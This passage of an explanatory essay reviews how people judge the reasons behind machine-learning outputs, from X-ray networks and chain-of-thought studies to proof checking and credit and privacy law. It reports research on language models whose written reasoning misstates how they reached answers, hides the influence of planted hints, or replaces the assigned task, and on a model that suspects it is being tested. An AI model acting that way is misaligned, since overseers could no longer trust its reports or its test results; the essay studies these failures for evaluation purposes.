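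Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's choices, then tried new positions, and all four improved. The study was small and had no untaught group for comparison, so part of the improvement may have come from practice.

Findings are easier to test in chess than in medicine. Anyone who doubts one of AlphaZero's plans can play it out against a strong opponent, so a concept is much less likely to reflect how somebody collected the data. A pathologist who doubts the tumour-adipose feature can check it against old slides from patients with recorded outcomes, but how those patients were selected and treated may affect the result.

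### Six steps

These cases suggest a procedure for a feature that predicts well but that nobody recognises:

1. Isolate the feature, so that researchers can measure it separately from the model's overall score.
2. Describe it, after looking at typical examples and at borderline ones.
3. See whether people can learn to recognise it in examples they haven't seen, and whether they agree with each other.
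4. Test it on independent data, preferably from another institution and with people who don't know the outcomes.
5. Look for a mechanism, meaning a reason why the feature should go with the outcome.
6. Try to explain it away. List what else differs between the cases with the feature and those without it, such as clinic, scanner, treatment and known risk factors, and compare cases that match on these. It also helps to copy the bean experiment and train the same kind of network to predict something the images can't plausibly contain. If that works too, the images are giving away information about how somebody collected them.

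| Step | Tumour cells beside fat | Knee pain | Beans and beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Passed | Not passed | Not passed |
| Describe | Passed | Not passed | Not passed |
| Teach to people | Passed | Not passed | Not passed |
| Independent data | Passed, in another country | Only new patients from the same collection | Only images from the same collection |
| Mechanism | Partly, through the link to two genes | Not passed | Not passed |
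| Explain away | Partly: survived the check on depth, but treatment remains possible | Unsettled | Failed |
| **Steps fully passed** | **4 of 6** | **0 of 6** | **0 of 6** |

The chess concepts pass three: the researchers isolated them, people learned them, and the learning carried over to new positions.

The knee-pain network and the bean network get the same total for different reasons. Researchers have traced the bean network's information to a source other than the knee. The explanation proposed for the knee-pain network is medically plausible, because an arthritic joint can hurt in ways that a coarse grade doesn't record. By Sullivan's standard, that makes the network a good reason to search for the missing signs, and the next step would be to isolate one. A clinic that used the network's scores to choose patients for surgery would be relying on a feature that nobody has yet identified.

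Even four of the six steps may not be enough for routine use. In 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no case in which pathologists routinely used a tissue feature first discovered by a deep-learning model.

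## Judging the written reasoning of language models

An X-ray network outputs only a score, so people have to find out for themselves what the score depended on. A language model can write out its reasons, often as a series of steps before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The written argument may be bad, or it may not be what produced the answer, so the model may be harder to check than it seems.

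Whether written reasoning is correct and whether it shows how the answer was reached are separate questions. A student who copies a neighbour's answer can still write a perfect solution above it, and another student may honestly describe a method that doesn't work.

### Flawed steps behind correct answers

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, analysed 10,734 written solutions from three small language models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The tasks were school mathematics problems, science questions, and questions that require facts from several sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of the correct answers came with reasoning that Advani's method scored as flawed. The method has three steps:

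1. A program splits each solution into steps.
2. Three other language models judge every step. A correct step gets 1, a partly flawed step 0.5 and a wrong step 0, and the majority decides.
3. The average over all steps is the solution's score. A solution counts as flawed if it scores below 0.8.

The verdict therefore depends on the length of the solution. One wrong step out of four gives 0.75, which counts as flawed. One wrong step out of ten gives 0.9, which passes, even if every later step depends on it. Advani acknowledges that an average can miss a solution that fails as a whole.

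The three judges agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.657 on 500 steps), but judges can agree and still be wrong. Advani also sorted 1,000 flawed steps by hand and found that most were wrong calculations, but doesn't report how many flagged steps were actually correct.

For *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected solutions from a range of models to 2,500 problems in science, mathematics and engineering. Human annotators found that 16.98% of the solutions had a correct answer but a flawed derivation. In their example, a model asked for the area of a circle with a radius of 2 uses the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and gets 4π. The answer is correct because the area, πr², is also 4π. With a radius of 3, the same mistake would give 6π instead of 9π.

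The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Advani's is a share of correct answers and Wang's is a share of all solutions. If 70 of every 100 solutions in Wang's sample had correct answers, the 17 with flawed derivations would be 24% of the correct ones.

Such cases matter partly because developers train models on them. A common method rewards a model whenever its final answer is correct, so it would also reward the solution with the wrong circle formula. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters this way, then trained another copy that got the reward only if a checking model also accepted the derivation. The second copy averaged 47.1% on seven tests, compared with 43.2% for the first. But on one of those tests, the second copy scored 31.6% and the first scored 41.3%.

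### How often a flagged error is real

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of engineering problems that allows a stricter check. A computer program generates each problem, picking the numbers and calculating the answer and every intermediate quantity. The October 2026 version of the paper uses two tests to look for flawed steps behind correct answers. One recalculates the arithmetic that the model wrote down. In the other, a language model compares the remaining steps with the correct solution.

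Fifteen engineering experts then labelled 300 solutions step by step. In solutions with correct answers, the judging model had flagged 15 steps as errors, and the experts agreed with 7 of them. With so few flags, the true share of correct flags could be anywhere from 21% to 73%, but even at 73%, more than a quarter of the judge's flags would be wrong. The arithmetic test was much more dependable. In a separate sample, an expert confirmed 171 of its 189 flags.

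Together, the two tests found only 36% of the flawed steps that the experts had marked inside correct answers. Of the 178 marked steps, 175 were slips in calculation, so Gull and colleagues planted 60 mistakes of principle to see how the tests handled them. In one step, for example, they defined the hydraulic radius of a channel as its wetted perimeter divided by its area, instead of the area divided by the perimeter, but kept the numbers from the correct formula. The arithmetic test caught none of the 60 and the judging model caught 19.

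An automatic judge can therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate of flawed reasoning. Halving Advani's figures would not correct them, because the judges, models and tasks were different.

Judges that check only the final answer are even worse at detecting flawed reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested several checking models on solutions with correct answers and flawed derivations. CompassVerifier, which its developers built to check answers, identified 4.7% of them as flawed, and the general-purpose GPT-OSS-120B identified 45.9%. Wang's team deliberately chose difficult cases, keeping only solutions on which GPT-OSS-120B gave different verdicts when asked eight times.

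A model may not recognise a bad argument even when it wrote the argument to be bad. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models write correct answers with deliberately flawed reasons, and then had each model judge its own work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o scored 1.00, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.33 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. A low score could also mean that the model had failed to write a flawed reason. A high score isn't very reassuring either, because in a medical comparison, the models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

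### Rates for models from 2026

Advani's rates do not describe frontier models. They come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Advani warns that they may not hold even for other small models. Gull and colleagues tested eleven newer and mostly larger ones, including these five:

| Model | Final-answer score | Correct answers with an arithmetic flag | Correct answers with a flag from the judging model |
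|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 14.3% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 14.7% | 20.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek are almost equally accurate, but one in seven of Sonnet's correct answers contains a flagged calculation, compared with about one in 170 of DeepSeek's. Sonnet shows more calculations per solution (5.3 against 3.3), but that explains only a small part of the difference. A flagged error can be tiny, such as writing 0.95300 where the correct value is 0.95263.

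These flags also cover only part of what the models wrote. Many recent models first produce a long stretch of reasoning, which the provider returns separately, and then write a tidy solution for the user. Gull and colleagues checked only the solution. A mistake there may not have affected the answer, because the model may already have worked it out.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which looked for shortcuts in solutions to difficult science problems, reports much higher rates. It estimates that the three strongest models took shortcuts in about 37% of their solutions in mathematics, 22% in physics and 38% in chemistry. An automatic auditor had flagged about 31%, 13% and 21%, and the researchers corrected these figures using 300 solutions that experts with PhDs had labelled without seeing the auditor's results.

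The correction allows for both kinds of mistake. Suppose the auditor flags 31 of every 100 solutions, the experts confirm 80% of its flags, and they find shortcuts in 17% of the solutions it passed. (The 80% and 17% are invented.) The estimated rate is then

0.31 × 0.80 + 0.69 × 0.17 ≈ 0.37.

The estimate is higher than the flag rate because the auditor missed more shortcuts than it wrongly reported. Gull's rates have not been corrected this way, so they are better for deciding which solutions to read than for ranking models by how well they reason.

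### How Claude added 36 and 59

All these studies judge the written argument. Researchers need evidence beyond the text to find out whether that argument produced the answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds two-digit numbers. They approximated its internal calculations with features that people could interpret, and mapped how those features influenced one another. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel calculations. One produced a rough total near 92. The other used only the last digits and gave the final digit of the sum, which is 5 whenever a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The model combined the two results to get 95.

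When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The map showed the same two calculations as before and no carrying.

The researchers also tested whether the last-digit feature affected the output. The same feature was active when the model predicted 1995 as the year in a journal citation. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

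The method gives the correct answer whenever the rough total is less than 5 away from the true one. Here the rough total is 92, and the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. Few people add on paper like this, so the method fails the standard of human-likeness, but it uses only relevant information and there is no obvious reason to expect it to stop working. The fault is in the model's report that it carried the 1, which is a good justification for 95 but not how the model arrived at it.

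The researchers think the mismatch arose because the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, which were written by people who carried the 1.

In this case, the model gave its answer before anyone asked about the method, so the description couldn't have contributed to the answer. But steps written before an answer can contribute to it. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64 partway through a problem, the researchers found that it did calculate the root, as its text said.

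*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a worse case with the same model, in which the reason and the report were both wrong. The model had to multiply 5 by a cosine it couldn't calculate, and the user had suggested that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The user's suggestion was a bad reason for choosing that number, because the user could have been mistaken, and anyone reading the steps would think that the model had confirmed the suggestion independently.

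Models also sometimes make a mistake in the written steps and correct it internally without mentioning the correction, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. In Advani's example, a model asked to find 15% of 80 writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, and then that 80 × 0.2 = 12. The answer is correct, but 80 × 0.2 is 16. Advani treats this as flawed reasoning, but the model could equally have multiplied by 0.15, which does give 12, and misreported the step. A method that scores written steps can't distinguish between these cases, so the 50% to 69% is a rate of flawed text, and the rate of flawed computation could be quite different.

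### How often the text omits an influence

Researchers can't map the internal calculations for every answer, so they usually test written reasoning by planting a hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes one version:

1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly without help.
2. Add a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer. Since the hint is the only thing that changed, it very probably caused the switch.
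4. Count how many of these solutions acknowledge the hint's influence.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions correctly, changes its answer on 50 of them after seeing a hint, and mentions the hint's influence in 8 of those 50 cases. Its acknowledgement rate is 8/50, or 16%. This rate excludes the 150 questions on which the model ignored the hint, so it doesn't mean that 84% of all the model's reasoning is misleading.

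*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues of reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought. When these models relied on a hint, they acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. The paper adds that they are still more faithful than models without such training.

The same problem occurs without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who asked frontier models pairs of questions such as "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?". Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave reasons each time. At least one set of reasons must have been wrong. A bias towards answering "yes", which neither set mentioned, may have influenced the answers more than the stated reasons did. A buyer can run this test without access to the model's internals.

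A model's written reasoning can also mention the influence and still mislead. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied tasks in which a model had to stay faithful to a source document. On what the study calls opposing sources, 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's chains of thought argued that the source was misinformation, and the output then departed from it. This reasoning looks responsible on its own, and only a reader who also has the original instructions can see that the model replaced the task with a different one. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning that it was departing from the document. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3% of its chains rated faithful.

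Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found this. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and those later steps can't have influenced it. A developer can test whether the reasoning affects the answer by cutting the text short or inserting an error into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need that part of the text. If the answer changes to match the inserted error, the text affects the answer, though factors the text doesn't mention may also affect it.

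An omission matters less when the reader can confirm the conclusion from the text. Readers don't need to know how Haiku added 36 and 59, because they can check the sum. If a model recommends refusing a loan and cites the applicant's income, the bank can check the income, but it can't tell from the text whether the applicant's name affected the recommendation.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

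A mathematical theorem is the extreme case of a conclusion that people can confirm from the text. If every step of its proof is valid, the theorem is true, even if the model found the proof by guessing or by working backwards from a hint.

Someone still has to check the steps, and language models are imperfect checkers. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found cases in which the checking model repeated a proof's flawed reasoning word for word and approved it. With one set of instructions, models approved almost no bad proofs, but perhaps only because the instructions made them reject almost everything. Small models became reliable at finding errors when the researchers combined several sets of instructions.

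A proof checker is an ordinary program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The proof has to be in a formal language such as Lean. The result doesn't depend on how confident the wording is or on who or what wrote the proof.

In December 2026, Anthropic published a proof by one of its models that settles the invariant subspace problem, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Roughly, an operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, and an invariant subspace is a smaller space inside it whose points the operator always keeps within that smaller space. The model constructed an operator that has none, so the answer is no. Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of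 the argument.

The checkers confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask. Suppose somebody had left out the condition "infinite-dimensional". A one-dimensional space is a line, and the only smaller space it contains is a single point, which counts as trivial. Any operator on a line would then be a counterexample, and a checker would accept a very short proof that was irrelevant to the real problem. Reading the statement and its definitions is much less work than reading the proof, but it takes someone who knows the subject.

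The check also doesn't cover what the model writes about the proof in ordinary language, so a summary of the main idea could be as inaccurate as Haiku's account of carrying the 1.

### Good behaviour and suspected tests

No comparable check exists for a model's conduct. Nobody has written a formal statement of good behaviour that covers every situation, so a checker has nothing to verify. Instead, developers put the model in test situations and watch what it does.

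A model could pass these tests because it detects signs that it is being tested. It would then be relying on those signs as the pneumonia network relied on the hospital. The signs accompany the right output during evaluation but are missing in use. In November 2026, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

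Counting only the tests in which the model wrote nothing about being tested may not avoid the problem. Models often rely on a hint without mentioning it, and they could respond to the signs of a test in the same way. It would be better to give the model the same task with and without those signs and compare what it does. If it behaves worse when they are gone, its good record in the tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. If it behaves the same, that is some reassurance, but only about the signs the developer removed.

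## Choosing who judges the reason

A person has to judge whether signs of a portable scanner are an acceptable reason to suspect pneumonia, since no proof checker can. It often matters who that person is, because a developer, a radiologist and a patient know and want different things.

Müller and colleagues argue that a human has to judge the reason, because a model learns only from its data, and deciding whether a correlation is valid can require knowledge from outside the data. Their method showed that in a collection of lemon photographs, close-ups tended to be labeled "bad quality" and distant shots "good quality". People know that the camera's distance doesn't affect a lemon's quality, but a program can't learn this from the photographs alone.

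### How well people judge explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to answer "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students answered some questions about it, then answered them again after seeing LIME's explanations:

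| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change, though probably not for 13 more students naming the snow.

People without technical training also did well when they knew the subject. Ribeiro and colleagues took the newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting" and made a second version without many of the words that wouldn't carry over to other texts. The original scored higher on newsgroup posts (94.0% versus 88.6%) but lower on web pages about Christianity and atheism (57.3% versus 69.0%), so anyone choosing by newsgroup score would have picked the version that did worse on the web pages. Workers recruited online, who had only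 a basic knowledge of religion, saw explanations of both versions and were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world.

Snow and message headers are easy to recognise as irrelevant. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested professionals on less obvious faults. They gave 11 data scientists a model that used American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, along with charts of how it worked. They had planted several faults, such as replacing the real age of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 expressed any confusion or suspicion about the jump. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were looking for, yet rated their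 understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half of them saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the real charts. Across both groups, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not. Some invented reasons for what they saw. One participant, looking at a real chart, explained that widowed people probably earned more because they were more likely to inherit assets. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model with nonsensical charts. By contrast, the people in Adebayo's study were hesitant, giving faulty dog-breed classifiers a middling score after seeing explanations.

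Written reasoning is easier to read than a chart, but people miss faults in it too. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one chain of reasoning each. In each chain, a model judged whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted a fault in most of the chains.

| Planted fault | Readers who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
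|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers who overlooked a fault trusted the model almost as much (3.12) as readers of sound reasoning did. Fewer readers reported an error when the text used words like "definitely" and "obvious" (40.5%) than when it used words like "might" and "perhaps" (50.4%). Some readers may have thought a missing step too obvious to need stating, so the 39.4% isn't purely a measure of carelessness.

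Park and colleagues gave the same task to six AI models, which found between 30% and 68% of the missing steps. Asking specifically about missing steps raised the rate to 90%, but the models then also reported errors in half of the sound chains.

Trust in the model correlated strongly with agreement with its verdict (0.82). The study can't show which caused which. Having people judge the reasoning before they see the verdict might still be worthwhile, though Park and colleagues didn't test this.

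### Better understanding can mean less trust

Whether understanding a model should make people trust it more depends on the model, though developers sometimes hope it will. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, ran a series of surveys with 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw seven loan decisions with charts explaining them. The main model was plainly biased, approving 24% of men and 1.4% of women on test data.

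Among the 438 people who saw charts from existing tools, those who understood the model better trusted it less. The correlation was weak (−0.28, so understanding accounted for about 8% of the variation in trust), and the researchers' analysis suggests it arose because people who understood the model were more likely to notice its bias. Other participants saw a fairer model and trusted it more. The drop in trust was therefore a sign that the explanations were working. A company that chose its charts by how much trust they produced would have picked the ones that made the bias hardest to notice.

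A company could also do this on purpose through the design of its charts. In another experiment, two groups saw the same biased model, but one group's chart was simpler and the other's had extra plots that appeared when the user pointed at a feature. People with the extra plots perceived less bias and trusted the model slightly more, although the two groups understood it almost equally well.

People's own interests affected their judgment too. They trusted the model more when they expected it to give them a loan.

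### When the expert is wrong

Even experts can misjudge a model's answer, because the solution they check it against can be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations, with solutions, from theoretical physicists and gave the problems to AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have made errors in several of them. The researchers went back to the physicists and found subtle mistakes in the physicists' solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

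*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in widely used physics tests. Physicists reviewed questions on which the official grading had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol as wrong. In the three tests that draw on published exercises, the question, the answer key or the grading was at fault in 148 of 152 cases, and the model was wrong in the other four. In one case, the grading program marked P/(3√6) wrong because the key had √6P/18, which is equal.

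Both teams started from disagreements, so nobody would have had a reason to look again if a model and a physicist had made the same mistake, or if a grading program had accepted a wrong answer. The corrected scores could therefore be a little too high. But the cases are good evidence that when a model and an expert disagree, somebody should check both answers.

Physicists can check an objection by repeating the calculation. A radiologist who objects to an unfamiliar lung texture as a reason has no calculation to repeat, so a reviewer has to ask why she objects. She may know something about lungs that counts against the texture, or she may never have seen it before.

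### Rules that people can read but not make sense of

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas think most calls for explanation mix up two problems. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) calls a rule inscrutable if people can't follow it even when they can inspect all of it, and nonintuitive if they can follow it but can't see why it should be true. For example, one study found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs, and it isn't clear why.

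The two problems need different remedies. An inscrutable rule needs a clearer description. A nonintuitive one needs an account of why the pattern exists, which a list of important features doesn't provide. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually skip this second step:

1. An explanation describes a rule, such as "the model answers 'wolf' when there is snow".
2. The description doesn't establish whether the rule is a good one.
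3. People decide that by intuition. They know that snow isn't part of a wolf, and they can guess how the mistake came about.
4. Intuition works when a rule is obviously right or obviously wrong. But much of the value of machine learning lies in finding true patterns that nobody would have thought of, and intuition is a poor guide to those.
5. So somebody who wants to approve or reject such a rule needs other evidence.

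Doctors could reject the pneumonia project's asthma rule because they knew how hospitals treat asthma patients. Selbst and Barocas consider a hypothetical rule based on skin cancer instead. Doctors would have been wrong to dismiss such a rule automatically, but none could have explained it convincingly.

Convincing stories aren't very reliable. The one about the wolves and huskies would have seemed just as good with the animals swapped. While writing about it, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up.

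They also point out that people who rely on intuition have to choose a default for the strange cases. In the asthma and snow examples, the default is to keep a feature unless somebody can see that it is wrong. Some legal scholars prefer to exclude a feature unless somebody can explain it. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine an employer whose model selects applicants by their taste in music, which predicts job performance but is also related to a legally protected characteristic, such as race. If the employer can't explain why musical taste predicts performance, Grimmelmann and Westreich would presume that the model is using it as a stand-in for the protected characteristic.

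Selbst and Barocas reply that musical taste might reflect some other, unknown trait that does affect performance. That is possible, but the employer has the data and money to look for such a trait, and a rejected applicant does not. The stricter default therefore seems right for jobs and loans when a feature also correlates with race or sex. The looser default would do little harm in an app that identifies birds.

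When reviewers can't judge a reason by intuition, Selbst and Barocas suggest looking at how people developed the model. Developers should document their choices, including the alternatives they rejected and the constraints they worked under. A reviewer who can't tell whether browser choice is a sensible reason to hire somebody can still find out whether the employer tried the rule at other workplaces, compared it with a more direct measure of reliability, or checked whether it disadvantaged older applicants. Such records can be evidence that the developer took care, but they can't establish that the rule is right. Because the developer writes them, somebody else should check at least some of the entries against the data.

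### What each party knows and wants

Five groups have some claim to judge a model's reasons. They differ in which of Bell and Wang's four standards (relevance, generalizability, human-likeness and harm) they can apply.

| Party | What they know | What they stand to gain | Standards they can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The training data, the test results and the versions they rejected | Sales, or a published result | Generalizability, if others can check the tests |
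| Domain experts, such as radiologists | The subject, and how skilled people do the task | Keeping their authority, or getting help with tedious work | Relevance and human-likeness |
| Users, such as a hospital or bank | What the output is for, and local conditions | Lower costs and faster decisions | Relevance to their purpose, and generalizability to their site |
| Regulators | The law, and complaints from many sites | Avoiding a scandal, which can make them too lax or too strict | Harm, where the law defines it |
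| People affected | Their own circumstances, and what a wrong decision costs them | A decision in their favour | Harm, and errors of fact about themselves |

Developers know the most about the model and also have the strongest reason to approve it. Excluding them would waste their knowledge, so they are usually required to supply the evidence while someone else decides.

Domain experts are less independent than they look. A radiologist who insists that a network use only the signs she was taught may be defending her usual way of working rather than protecting patients. One way to find out is to ask several experts separately. If they disagree about whether a feature belongs to the task, a single expert's objection doesn't count for much.

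Only the people affected by a model's decisions suffer the consequences of its errors, but a patient or borrower usually sees just one decision, which isn't enough to tell whether the model is reliable. A borrower may know for certain, however, that he made a payment the bank recorded as missed.

### Reasons that people can contest

The people affected by a model may still be owed its reasons, even if they are poor judges of it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people subject to certain automated decisions the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote ask what a person needs to know to use that right. They define contestability as having enough information to demand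 that somebody revoke the decision.

They separate this from recourse, which means knowing how to get a better decision next time. A bank may tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned $5,000 more. This helps her plan, but gives her little basis for objecting. If the bank had also recorded somebody else's unpaid debt under her name, the statement about income wouldn't reveal the error.

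Huang and Grote suggest letting people run a limited number of their own queries on the model. A woman who suspects her sex counted against her could resubmit her application with only her sex changed. She would have a strong basis for a complaint if the result changed, but an unchanged result wouldn't prove that her sex played no part, because the model might infer it from her job or first name.

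Some philosophers go further and argue that a government or hospital has no right to use a model it can't explain. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the most developed version, by the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure. It relies on John Rawls's idea of public reason, according to which people in power must justify their decisions with reasons that citizens of very different outlooks could accept. The argument runs:

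1. A decision that affects somebody's vital interests is legitimate only if such reasons are available for it.
2. An organisation can't provide those reasons unless it can explain how it reached the decision.
3. So organisations that use algorithms for such decisions should have a legal duty to be able to explain them.

Maclure argues that institutions compensate for the opacity of human thinking, in reply to the objection that people are opaque too. A judge may not know all her own motives, but she hears both sides and a higher court can review her decision. He sees no comparable safeguards for an unexplained algorithm.

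Da Silva rejects step 2. A health service can give patients good public reasons for using a diagnostic tool, such as clinical trial results and a regulator's safety review, without knowing how the tool reached any particular output. Public reason therefore doesn't require explainable AI if it requires only a justification for permitting the tool. If it requires knowledge of the tool's inner workings, the argument faces the familiar objections that explanation methods can mislead and that such a requirement might exclude the most accurate tools. Da Silva would rather strengthen the bodies that review medical products. He acknowledges that people often criticise these bodies' standards of evidence and that some tools escape review altogether.

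His reply is persuasive for medicine, where a trial can show whether patients do better. It is less persuasive for decisions where the complaint is about the reason itself. A trial could show that an insurer's model predicts claims well, but it couldn't show whether a man is paying more because of his sex.

### How lawmakers have divided the job

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down an applicant to give the specific, principal reasons. Under the regulation's official commentary, if the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the car's age counted against the applicant.

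An applicant who gets such a notice can correct a mistake about her car, but she can't judge whether its age is a good reason because nobody has told her why it matters. Selbst and Barocas therefore say that the credit laws address inscrutable rules but not nonintuitive ones. In an advisory bulletin, the Federal Reserve Board has recommended the stricter standard that each feature have a "nexus" with creditworthiness, to reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

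In American insurance, actuaries and state regulators apply different tests. Under the actuarial profession's standard on risk classification, actuaries should choose characteristics that are related to expected losses, but they don't have to establish cause and effect. State regulators ask for more. In a 2020 white paper on predictive models, their national association advised reviewers to obtain a "rational explanation" for the variables an insurer uses, meaning a plausible account, understandable to an educated layperson, of how the variable is connected with the risk of a loss. Insurers don't need strict proof of causation.

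So the actuary checks that the correlation exists, and the regulator checks that it makes sense to the public. The regulator's check is weaker than it sounds, because people are good at inventing plausible explanations. The data scientist who explained widows' incomes by inheritance could probably have explained most insurance variables. Regulators could make the check harder to pass by asking what else should be true if the explanation is right. Suppose an insurer says that drivers who pay for the whole year at once make fewer claims because they are more careful. Those drivers should then also have fewer speeding fines, which the insurer can check.

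In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what people can demand to know about automated decisions, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the GDPR entitled the customer to an explanation, in terms an ordinary person can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but saying how far different data would have changed the result could be.

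The court also ruled that if a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. A specialist can therefore examine details that the customer never gets.

Huang and Grote's distinction suggests a weakness in this ruling. A customer who learns how different data would have changed the result knows how to get the next contract, but may still not know whether the refusal was a mistake.

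### Letting several parties set the tests

An organisation can let parties with different interests each write stress tests, instead of choosing one judge. A stress test checks whether a model still behaves acceptably under a particular change or in a particular group of cases. The advantage is that people who would suffer from a model's failure have a strong reason to look for tests it will fail, which its developer mostly lacks.

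For the pneumonia network, the parties might write tests like these:

- The developer tests it on X-rays from a scanner it hasn't met before.
- Radiologists erase the metal tokens, or swap them between sick and healthy patients, and check that the scores barely move.
- The hospital runs it on last month's patients, at the threshold its doctors will use.
- A patients' group compares the share of missed cases among men and women, and among patients from different neighbourhoods.
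- The regulator keeps a set of X-rays that none of the others has seen.

Each party should write down what counts as a pass before anyone runs the model. Otherwise the developer can argue afterwards that a failed test was unfair, and a critic can keep adding tests until the model fails one.

A good model will sometimes fail even a fair test by chance. If five parties write four independent tests each, and a good model has a 5% chance of failing any one of them, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The parties therefore have to agree beforehand which failures rule the model out and which only require a repeat with new cases. They also need somebody to check the tests, as the physicists' wrong solutions show.

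The parties won't have equal resources. A company can pay a team to spend months writing tests, while a patients' group may not have anyone who can program. Unless someone pays for technical help for the group, its test will probably be the weakest.

### Which judge for which complaint

A workable rule is to give each complaint to the people who have the knowledge to settle it, and to have someone else check their decision if they would gain from a particular answer. That gives the following assignments:

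| Complaint | Who decides | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation describes the model wrongly | A technical tester who doesn't work for the developer | Permission to change the feature and watch the output |
| The feature has nothing to do with the task | Several domain experts, after the user has said what the output is for | Examples of the feature, without the model's verdicts |
| The feature will stop working here | The organisation that will use the model, with the developer obliged to supply the evidence | Results from its own site |
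| No person would reason like this | Nobody can reject the model on this ground alone, but domain experts can require an investigation | Evidence of where the feature comes from |
| The feature is harmful or unfair | Lawmakers and regulators, or, where no law applies, a panel that includes people affected and excludes the developer | Who gets the wrong outputs, and what happens to them |
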